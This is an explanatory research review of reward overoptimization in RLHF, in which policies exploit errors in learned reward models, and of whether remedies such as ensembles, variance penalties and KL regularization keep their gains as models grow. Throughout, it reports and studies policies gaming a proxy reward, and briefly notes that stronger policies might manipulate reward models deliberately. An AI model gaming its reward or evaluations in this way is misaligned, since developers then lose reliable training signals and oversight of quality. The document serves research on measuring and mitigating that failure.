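# How the gains from reward overoptimization mitigations change with policy and reward model size

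## Overoptimization, its remedies, and what counts as a gain

Reward overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. The score keeps rising, but quality as people would judge it rises for a time and then stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and much of the literature classes it as "reward hacking".

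The usual setting for reward overoptimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. People cannot grade every answer this training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then use its scores to train the first network, the policy. The reward model makes mistakes, and optimization tends to favor answers that it scores too highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

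Several remedies reduce the damage from overoptimization in published experiments, but most of those experiments used models with between a few million and a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers disagree about whether the remedies help larger models as much. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "larger" and "gain".

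### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-3 model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy with reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.

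To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model, removes the last layer (the one that outputs probabilities for the next word) and substitutes a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. Training then minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where y⁺ is the answer the labeler preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, a lead of three points 95%. Only gaps matter. Adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so anyone who compares scores across reward models has to line them up first.

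The labels are noisy, with labelers in the InstructGPT project agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. The main problem, however, is that a reward model can predict preferences well on the kinds of answers it saw in training but badly on others, and optimization moves the policy toward those others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, frames this as a shift between two distributions. Accurate predictions on the training data do not guarantee accurate predictions on the answers that the optimized policy will produce.

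### Two ways to optimize against it

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It samples n answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a 1.2-billion-parameter (1.2B) policy answers the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter (12M) reward model picks "A sponge". With n = 100, it picks a description of a tornado. The reward model's score rises from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger reference model falls from 0.48 to −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer is a pothole, which the reference model scores at 0.55. Scores on a single question can therefore rise and fall as n grows, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

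To plot such curves, researchers need a unit for how hard they have optimized. The common choice is KL distance. Sample answers from the optimized policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under that policy than under the starting one, and average. The result is zero for an unchanged policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the literature uses a formula:

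$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With n = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.91 and the fraction is 0.999, which leaves 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes sixty times as many samples, so the compute required grows quickly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, where generating and scoring answers to 1,000 prompts already took about 700 GPU-hours.

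The formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and give a counterexample to equality. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favors 1, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when no single answer is likely, because the n samples are then almost certainly all different. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is accurate enough for paragraph-length answers and moderate n.

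Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the policy. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, the algorithm nudges the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of small steps. Nearly everyone adds a KL penalty, so that the quantity the algorithm maximizes is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

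with π the current policy, π₀ the starting one and λ the penalty coefficient. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already used this term, either with constant λ or with λ adjusted during training to hit a target KL. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

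KL distances aren't comparable between PPO and best-of-n, because PPO requires far more KL to reach the same reward. A claim like "the remedy works up to 10 nats" therefore needs to specify the optimizer.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization properly takes a very large number of human judgements, at many points along many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labeled pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout.

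Two curves fit the results. Write d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the gold score, set to zero at the start:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. This is stronger support than a curve fitted after the fact usually has. The RL form has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they note that it probably fails there.

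The coefficient α is the gold score gained per unit of d before overoptimization sets in. It is lower than the proxy's slope because part of the rise in proxy score is noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance (both normally distributed), half of every apparent improvement is noise. This kind of noise never makes the gold score turn down. The downturn comes from β, which measures how fast the return decays with distance. Gao and colleagues attribute this decay mostly to answers outside the reward model's training range. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

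The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gold score and the d at which it occurs. In the fits, β falls as the proxy reward model grows, and the two policy sizes tested peaked at nearly the same KL.

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the design using open models, with a 1.4B policy, proxies of 7M, 44M and 1.3B, and a 7B gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the design to larger models and to fiction, with a 32B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 14B, and policies of 0.6B to 8B. Its proxies write out a verdict on two stories instead of giving a number. It used online DPO, a relative of PPO, as the optimizer and tested no ensemble or averaging remedy.

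The design uses a gold model in place of human judgement, but its agreement with people on heavily optimized answers is unknown. Increasing scale does not remove this weakness. Raychev and colleagues' gold model matched 79% of held-out reader votes on stories that people wrote, but they note that this establishes nothing about stories written by a policy after optimization.

### Four families of remedy

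Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, which should help if the models err on different answers. The combined score can be the average or the lowest score, and using the lowest guards against any one model scoring an answer too highly. In a finetune ensemble, all members share one pretrained model and differ only in the random seed of fine-tuning. A pretrain ensemble uses a separate pretraining run for each member, which takes much more compute.

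Weight averaging combines the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. A developer fine-tunes the models, then averages each parameter across them to produce one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. WARM is the best-known version. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that this line of work has been limited to reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

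Uncertainty penalties lower the reward wherever its estimate seems unreliable. Coste and colleagues' version subtracts a multiple of the variance among the ensemble members' scores from their average, so it is also an ensemble method. Other versions compute the uncertainty analytically, without an ensemble.

Regularizers constrain either the policy or the reward model. The standard regularizer for the policy is the KL penalty. To regularize the reward model, a developer can add terms to its training loss or split the reward so that a feature prone to hacking is in a separate component. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that most model-based remedies let the policy exploit the same weaknesses throughout training, and proposes light updates to the reward model as the policy changes.

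### Which model grows

A remedy's gain could easily rise as the proxy grows and fall as the policy grows, or the reverse, so it matters which of the two an experiment scales. Some experiments scale the proxy and keep the policy fixed. Gao and colleagues did this with a 1.2B policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did it with a 7B policy and reward models from 7B to 72B. Fewer experiments scale the policy against a fixed proxy. Gao and colleagues tried policies of 1.2B and 6B, and Raychev and colleagues tried four sizes. Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model and the policy the same size, at 1.3B and then 6.7B, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175B against a 6B reward model, partly because 175B reward models could be unstable to train.

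The three gold-model studies above each used a single gold model, whose fixed size may bias their results. A 3B proxy is half the size of Gao and colleagues' 6B gold model and shares its architecture, so their disagreement might shrink as the proxy grows partly because the two models become more similar, in a way that a proxy and human judges would not. If a remedy gained less at 3B in such a setup, it would be hard to tell whether large reward models need less help or whether the proxy already matched its gold model closely.

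### Which gain

The fixed-setting gain is the improvement over the unmitigated baseline at the same KL penalty, KL distance or n. It can depend on which of these is held fixed, since two runs with the same penalty may end at different KL distances. The tuned gain compares the mitigated run and the baseline, each at its own best setting. The share of remaining headroom closed is the gain divided by the gap between the baseline and the best attainable result, so three points gained from 94% count for more than three points gained from 60%.

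The fixed-setting gain is the relevant measure for someone who cannot change their training configuration, and the tuned gain for someone who can. The tuned gain is the more demanding test. A remedy that only reduces the collapse at overly aggressive settings has a large fixed-setting gain but almost no tuned gain, because stopping earlier would have worked as well.

On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, a larger reward model can shrink a remedy's gain at a fixed KL distance while raising its gain at the peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 for every reward model, that β is 0.4 for a small one and 0.2 for a large one, and that a remedy always cuts β by a fifth. At a KL distance of 4 nats (d = 2, roughly best-of-150), the remedy adds 0.32 to the gold score with the small reward model and 0.16 with the large one. At the peak of each curve, it adds 0.16 with the small one and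 0.31 with the large one.

Results on real data are much the same. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of 220M, 770M and 3B parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and optimized a fixed 770M policy against them. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The table compares their five-member pretrain ensemble, which averages its members' scores, with the average single reward model. The differences and shares are calculated from their published averages.

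| Gain from the pretrain ensemble | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward, both at KL penalty 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO, reward, both at KL penalty 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| PPO, reward, each at its best KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-64, win rate, percentage points | 3.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Best-of-64, share of win-rate headroom closed | 11% | 28% | 32% |

The gain shrinks after the smallest size in the first row but grows with size in the second and third. The 0.97 in the corner is the least informative number in the table, because both 220M runs had collapsed at that penalty, to −0.82 with the ensemble and −1.78 without. The single reward model scored −0.40 once the penalty rose to 0.1, so most of the gain comes from limiting the damage at a setting nobody would choose. The tuned figures are also flawed, because both 3B runs did best at the lowest penalty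 tried and their true optima may lie outside the range.

Headroom also depends on the maximum win rate. The last row assumes a maximum of 100%, but Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can beat its starting policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. With that maximum, the shares become 12%, 30% and 36%.

Whether the gain shrinks with scale depends on which model grows and which gain is measured. The literature supports three views of what happens to remedies as models grow. The first, held by Coste and colleagues, is that the gains from ensembles are "orthogonal" to the gains from a larger reward model, so a developer can have both. The second is that a larger reward model is already harder to exploit, so a remedy has less to correct and its gain shrinks. The third, suggested by Eisenstein and colleagues' results, is that the members of an ensemble share some errors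 at every size, and those errors limit the ensemble's gain however large its members become.

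## The view that ensemble gains add to the gains from larger reward models

An ensemble is cheaper than a larger reward model. It needs only a few extra fine-tuning runs on a model the developer already has, while a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model, and pretraining is the expensive step. But if an ensemble's gains merely duplicated those of a larger model, a developer who could afford the larger model would have little reason to use an ensemble as well. Coste and colleagues claim that the two gains are "orthogonal", based on experiments with three sizes of reward model.

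"Orthogonal" could mean that an ensemble raises the gold score by the same amount at every reward model size, or only that it raises it by a useful amount at every size. The results support the second, weaker reading, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to combine an ensemble with larger reward models.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues trained k reward models, R₁ to Rₖ, and tried three rules for turning their scores into a single reward:

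$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) &= \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y)\\
R_{\text{worst}}(x,y) &= \min_i R_i(x,y)\\
R_{\text{var}}(x,y) &= R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y)-R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2
\end{aligned}$$

Here λ weights the variance among the members' scores and has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient.

Suppose all five ensemble members give a sound answer 1.2 points. Four give a flawed answer 1.0, and the fifth, which fails to detect the flaw, gives it 3.5. The mean ranks the flawed answer higher, 1.5 to 1.2, while the minimum ranks the sound one higher, 1.2 to 1.0. The variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 also ranks the sound answer higher, because the flawed answer's scores have a variance of 1.0, so the penalty reduces its score from 1.5 to 1.0.

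For this reason, Coste and colleagues call the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, but not the mean, conservative. The worst-case rule has nothing to tune, but it passes over good answers that one member underrates. The variance penalty is gentler, and most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well in their tests. All three rules fail if every member overrates an answer by the same amount, since the variance is then zero and the minimum equals the mean.

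### Results from 7M to 1.3B

The 1.4B policy and the proxies came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and the 7B gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. The starting policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled them. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in the noisy runs.

Each ensemble was a finetune ensemble of five members trained on the same data, including the same flipped labels. The members' random seeds changed only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

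With 44M reward models and best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the noisy labels, the mean ensemble still overoptimized, while the two conservative rules did not, at least up to the largest n tested.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the policy's quality. Coste and colleagues also extended the noisy 44M runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and scores with the conservative ensembles stayed close to their best. A test with 35% label noise gave similar results.

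In the paper's appendix, validation loss, the usual measure for choosing among trained models, did not predict which reward models would resist overoptimization. The 44M model with the highest loss resisted it, while others with lower losses did not. A developer who trains five models and keeps the one with the lowest loss may therefore keep one that the policy can exploit. An ensemble avoids this choice, which strengthens the practical case for using one.

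To compare sizes, Coste and colleagues tested each ensemble's final policy against the policies trained or selected with each of its five members alone. The gold model scored both policies' answers to every prompt, so a win rate of 50% means no gain. The table shows the results with 25% label noise.

| Ensemble's win rate over single reward models | 7M | 44M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
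| Best-of-12,500, variance-penalized | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, variance-penalized | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

Between 7M and 1.3B, the gain from ensembling dips only once, at 44M under best-of-n. Each ensemble is compared with single models the same size as its members, so the baseline also improves with size. A steady win rate against an improving baseline is a stronger result than the flat PPO row suggests.

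Under best-of-n, nearly all the gain at 1.3B comes from averaging, and the variance penalty adds only 1.5 points. The penalty matters more under PPO, probably because PPO keeps changing the policy and can move it toward answers on which the ensemble members disagree. With PPO, the mean ensemble won 50.8% of comparisons at 7M and 56.2% at 1.3B, so the penalty added 8.2 and 6.9 points, respectively. In the noisy 44M runs, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during training when PPO optimized the mean alone, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

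### How far these results reach

The 1.3B PPO figure comes from runs of 6,000 steps, while runs with the smaller reward models lasted 3,000. Coste and colleagues doubled the length because the policy changed more slowly against the larger reward models, and they report that the ensemble's lead became clearer with the extra training. The PPO gain at 1.3B is therefore real in their setup, but it appears late, at large KL distances, and would have been smaller at 3,000 steps. The best-of-n figures don't have this problem, because n was the same at every size.

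Most of these gains were measured at a fixed setting rather than at each method's best setting. With a single reward model, the gold score may have peaked at an n below 12,500. The 44M PPO comparison comes closer to comparing tuned methods, because each method used the KL penalty that gave it the best final gold score. But the single-model runs continued to the last step, so stopping them earlier could have reduced the difference.

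The published standard deviations are about 1 point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO, so the rise from 59.0% to 63.1% could be due to chance. These deviations measure how the result varied across the five single-model opponents. Each size had only one ensemble, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a different set of five seeds.

The fixed 7B gold model is about 1,000 times the size of the smallest proxy but only about five times the size of the largest, which could bias the comparison in either direction. If the largest proxy resembles the gold model too closely, the ensemble's gain should look too small at 1.3B, which would make the 73.8% more impressive. But the gain could look too large if a 1.3B proxy can learn most of the gold model's preferences, because its remaining errors may then be mainly random, and ensembles remove random errors best.

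Finally, all the experiments used a 1.4B policy, so they support a claim about larger reward models but not about larger policies. A larger policy could find weaknesses in the reward models that a 1.4B policy misses.

### Why random label noise favors averaging

The labels in this experiment were flipped at random, and ensembles handle random errors unusually well. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, then for a pair of answers that the gold model always ranks correctly, the reward gap that minimizes the training loss satisfies σ(gap) = 0.75, which gives log 3, or about 1.1 points. This gap is smaller than it would be with clean labels, but it still has the right sign, so a reward model trained on unlimited data with these labels would rank every such pair correctly.

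With 46,000 prompts, a network instead fits some of the flipped labels individually. The flips follow no pattern, so their effect on its scores for new answers depends partly on chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Ensemble members trained on the same wrong labels can therefore make different mistakes. This fits Coste and colleagues' measurements, in which the 44M members disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy.

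Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra for the mean. Write each member's error as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all members and uᵢ belongs to member i alone, with all of these independent and averaging zero. For k members, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k}$$

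Averaging reduces only the individual part of the error, u. A fourth member lowers its variance from a third of the original to a quarter, and a fifth member lowers it to a fifth. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four and usually little from four to five. The average variance among the members' scores is Var(u)(k − 1)/k, which doesn't contain the shared part, c, so a variance penalty cannot detect a mistake that every member makes.

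The same analysis gives an upper bound on how much best-of-n overstates the quality of its chosen answer. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, is at most √(2v log n), where n is the number of answers sampled and v is the error variance (or an upper bound on it). For a single reward model with an error variance of 1, the bound at n = 12,500 is 4.3 points. An ensemble of five models with fully independent errors lowers it to 1.9, but five models that share half their error variance lower it only to 3.4.

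Human mistakes are often less random than coin flips. If labelers choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time even when it is worse, the reward gap between the better and worse answers that minimizes the loss is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.4 points. Every ensemble member then learns to prefer the worse answer, whatever its seed. The 25% disagreement that Coste and colleagues imitate probably contains both random and systematic errors, but their noisy experiment uses only random errors, which averaging can remove.

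Whether an ensemble helps as much at larger sizes depends on which errors a larger reward model reduces. If the errors that members share and the errors specific to each member shrink by the same proportion, the ensemble still removes the same fraction of the total, but it removes a smaller fraction if size mainly reduces the member-specific errors. Larger networks can also memorize more wrong labels from a fixed dataset, which could keep their member-specific errors high. That might explain the 73.8% at 1.3B, though this is a conjecture.

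Label noise can't account for the whole gain. At 44M with clean labels, the variance-penalized ensemble won 57.2% of comparisons under best-of-n and 60.2% under PPO, only 1.0 and 2.8 points below the noisy figures. Its gain in gold score over the single model rose more sharply, from 30% with clean labels to 75% with noisy ones, which makes noise seem more important than the win rates suggest. Part of that rise may occur because noisy labels lower the single model's score, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of it.

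*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ran a low-compute replication over a wider range of label error rates, from about 5% to 45%. It trained 12,000 tiny reward models on embeddings, the numerical summaries of text that a language model computes internally. The models were either decision trees or neural networks with under 0.6M parameters, and each ensemble averaged ten of them. Averaging gave significant improvements, but the benefit was smaller at the lowest error rate. The pattern held for answers written by models of 2B, 7B and 8B parameters, which is some evidence that the gain isn't specific to a 1.4B policy. All the reward models were far smaller than any that developers use, so the replication provides little evidence about the effect of reward model size.

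### Retests since 2023

Coste and colleagues called for replications on other datasets and with larger language models. They kept their reward models fixed, so they also asked whether ensembles would help when developers update the reward model with new feedback during training.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that question in a closely related setup in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Kirk was an author of both papers). They used a 410M policy and the same 7B gold model, and ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimizing the policy. The ensemble combined the reward models from successive rounds, so its members differed in training data as well as seed. With 70M reward models, the mean ensemble did not significantly outperform the latest reward model alone. With 160M reward models, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved more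 than the other methods compared, and by the fourth round they approached the best method, which pooled the preference data from all rounds.

This goes beyond "orthogonal" by suggesting that a larger reward model can make an ensemble more useful. But the step from 70M to 160M is small, and an ensemble built from successive rounds includes early reward models that were not trained on the later policies' answers. Improving those early models might matter more than improving the members of an ensemble of five models trained on the same data.

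The results are less favorable at 8B. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on four public preference datasets and used them to train a 3B policy with PPO. They measured the policy's win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before PPO, the win rate was 14.6%.

| | Single model | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
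|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training step with the best win rate | 640 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| Best win rate against GPT-4o | 49.1% | 47.0% | 50.3% | 47.8% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 256 steps, but only the worst-case rule reached a higher peak, by 1.2 points. When each method was stopped at its best step, the ensembles gained almost nothing, though they still helped a developer who trained for too long. The 8B ensembles' win rates peaked and then fell, which conflicts with the stability that Coste and colleagues saw over 10,000 steps at 44M.

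Another test in the same paper suggests why the variance penalty had so little effect. Disagreement among the five 8B models was about as high on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. It also did not track the share of labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped, whereas noisy labels sharply raised disagreement in Coste and colleagues' 44M ensembles. If large ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model disagree no more where they are unreliable, a variance penalty cannot single out the unreliable rewards.

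*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support for ensembles with an 8B policy. It compares each ensemble rule only with the paper's own method, using GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaFarm prompts, that method beat plain PPO by 68% to 12%, with the rest ties. It beat the variance-penalized ensemble by 49% to 21% and the worst-case ensemble by 45% to 23%, so both ensembles were probably better than plain PPO. An ordinary KL penalty did about as well as the ensembles, losing to the paper's method by 51% to 20%. On prompts that test harmlessness, the KL penalty did clearly better than the ensembles, losing by 46% to 21%, while the ensembles lost by more than 60% to about 12%.

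Two other papers used the same ensemble rules as baselines. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) followed Coste and colleagues' PPO procedure for 3,000 steps and found a different ranking. The worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles overoptimized early and ended with low gold scores, while the mean ensemble did better. In *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of four 1.1B reward models generally reached lower gold scores than the single merged model the paper proposes.

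Each of these last four papers promotes a competing method, which gave the researchers little reason to tune the ensembles carefully. Each also tests the ensembles at a single reward model size or does not separate the effect of size. The weak 8B result could be due to the size of the reward models, the use of human preferences instead of random flips, or the choice of judge. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies only the reward model's size and uses human labels, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with smaller models.

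## The view that larger reward models leave less to correct

If a larger or better-trained reward model makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit, then using one already reduces overoptimization and leaves less for an ensemble or penalty to correct.

Two experiments support the premise that larger reward models are harder to exploit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) states it outright, and Gao and colleagues interpret their own curves the same way. By 2025, *UMM-RM* was treating the premise as background knowledge, remarking that policies exploit reward models especially when those models have too few parameters or too little data. Neither experiment tested a remedy at several reward model sizes, so the conclusion that added remedies help less with larger reward models is an inference.

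Some of the support is even weaker because it comes from validation loss, and a low validation loss doesn't guarantee that a reward model will withstand optimization. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, fits a power law to the validation loss of its reward models as their size grows, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit).

### Anthropic's split-data test

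Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized policies against the "train" reward models and scored the results with the "test" ones. The improvement is probably real if both scores rise together, but if only the train score rises, the policy is exploiting quirks of one reward model.

One study trained policies of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, each twice: once against a 52B reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. In every case, the scores from the training and test reward models agreed early in training and then diverged, with the test score lower. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually did poorly when a 52B test model scored them. Because the policy size is the same in both runs, this comparison isolates the effect of reward model size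 better than most later work.

However, these experiments may have the same bias as the gold-model studies. A 52B test model probably shares more errors with a 52B train model than with a 13M one, which would make the larger train model look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because train and test models may have correlated failures.

Even the 52B reward models had errors left to correct. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of a 52B policy taken during training and found that it had improved, but their ratings did not match the gains the reward model predicted.

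### How the curve changes with reward model size

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of size more precisely by varying the proxy from 3M to 3B parameters. They held the policy at 1.2B and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and used no KL penalty. The coefficient β, which measures how fast the return from further optimization decays, fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They interpret this as a steady improvement in robustness.

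The other coefficient, α, changed smoothly with proxy size under best-of-n, but under reinforcement learning a single value fitted every size. In those runs, a 3M proxy and a 3B proxy gave about the same initial return, and the larger one helped only later, by slowing the decay.

The trends are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changes a coefficient by about the same amount. If this continued, β would eventually reach zero, and no policy could overoptimize the reward model. The trend presumably bends before then, but the data stop at 3B parameters, so we can't tell where.

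The models tested also limit how far the results extend. Gao and colleagues excluded two proxy reward models with fewer than 3M parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend. They warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws may break down for policies that can.

### What a smaller β does to a remedy's gain

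The earlier invented example, in which a remedy cut β by a fifth, extends to a remedy that cuts β by any fraction r and leaves α alone. On the best-of-n curve, its gain at a fixed distance d is

$$d\big(\alpha-(1-r)\beta d\big)-d(\alpha-\beta d)=r\beta d^2$$

This shrinks in proportion to β, whatever α is. The curve's peak has a height of α²/4β, so when both runs stop at their own peaks the gain is

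$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4(1-r)\beta}-\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This grows as β falls. The table gives an example with invented values, α = 1 and r = 0.25, in which a larger reward model halves β.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Gain when each run stops at its own peak | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| KL distance of the baseline's peak | 6.25 nats | 25 nats |
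| Gain when each run uses its best n up to 60,000 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The 0.83 is out of reach in practice. By the best-of-n formula, 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, and the run with the remedy would peak at an even greater distance. The last row therefore caps n at 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, which gives about 10 nats. Under that cap, the tuned gain shrinks too. Once the reward model is good enough that both peaks lie beyond the cap, each run does best at the cap, and the tuned gain equals the fixed-distance gain there.

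For best-of-n with a fixed sampling budget, then, the argument that larger reward models leave less to correct holds up under these assumptions. Reinforcement learning is different because it can travel much further. Setting the slope of its curve, d(α − β log d), to zero puts the peak at

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 400. A remedy that cuts β by a fixed fraction would therefore produce a far larger gain at the peak with the larger reward model. However, the fitted curve can't be trusted over such distances, and a developer may stop well short of the peak because of cost.

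The calculation also assumes that r stays constant as the reward model grows, which needs to be tested experimentally. If β halved, r would have to fall from 25% to about 14% for the best-of-n gain at the peak to stay the same. If r fell further, the remedy would gain less by every measure. Gao and colleagues ran no ensembles, so r can't be estimated from their data at any size. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n win rates at a fixed n rose between 44M and 1.3B, which suggests that r may have increased in their setup.

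Gao and colleagues derive the gain from one remedy without assuming r. The remedy is to collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model k times during a run. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold score at a given total distance d rises by βd log k. Four rounds add 1.39βd, and halving β halves that gain, so even new data raises the score less at a fixed distance when the reward model is already robust.

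### Whether validation loss predicts robustness

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With a 12M proxy, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold much earlier than small ones, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, but once past it they generally improved faster with more data.

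Training on more distinct comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Averaged over proxy sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, while guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons took the same number of training steps as the four passes, but gave a loss of 0.655 and substantially better gold scores.

These results suggested that increasing reward model size and adding data might have similar effects. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 and called the result weak evidence for the hypothesis.

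If the hypothesis is right, the smooth loss curves in the scaling literature predict robustness, and a developer could estimate from a reward model's loss how much overoptimization is left for a remedy to correct. But Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not identify the robust model among several 44M reward models. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' plot, in which most points are averages over several random seeds. The plot therefore compares typical models of different sizes, while Coste and colleagues compared models that differed only in their seeds. Loss may track the typical robustness of models of a given size but miss the variation between seeds, which a finetune ensemble averages out.

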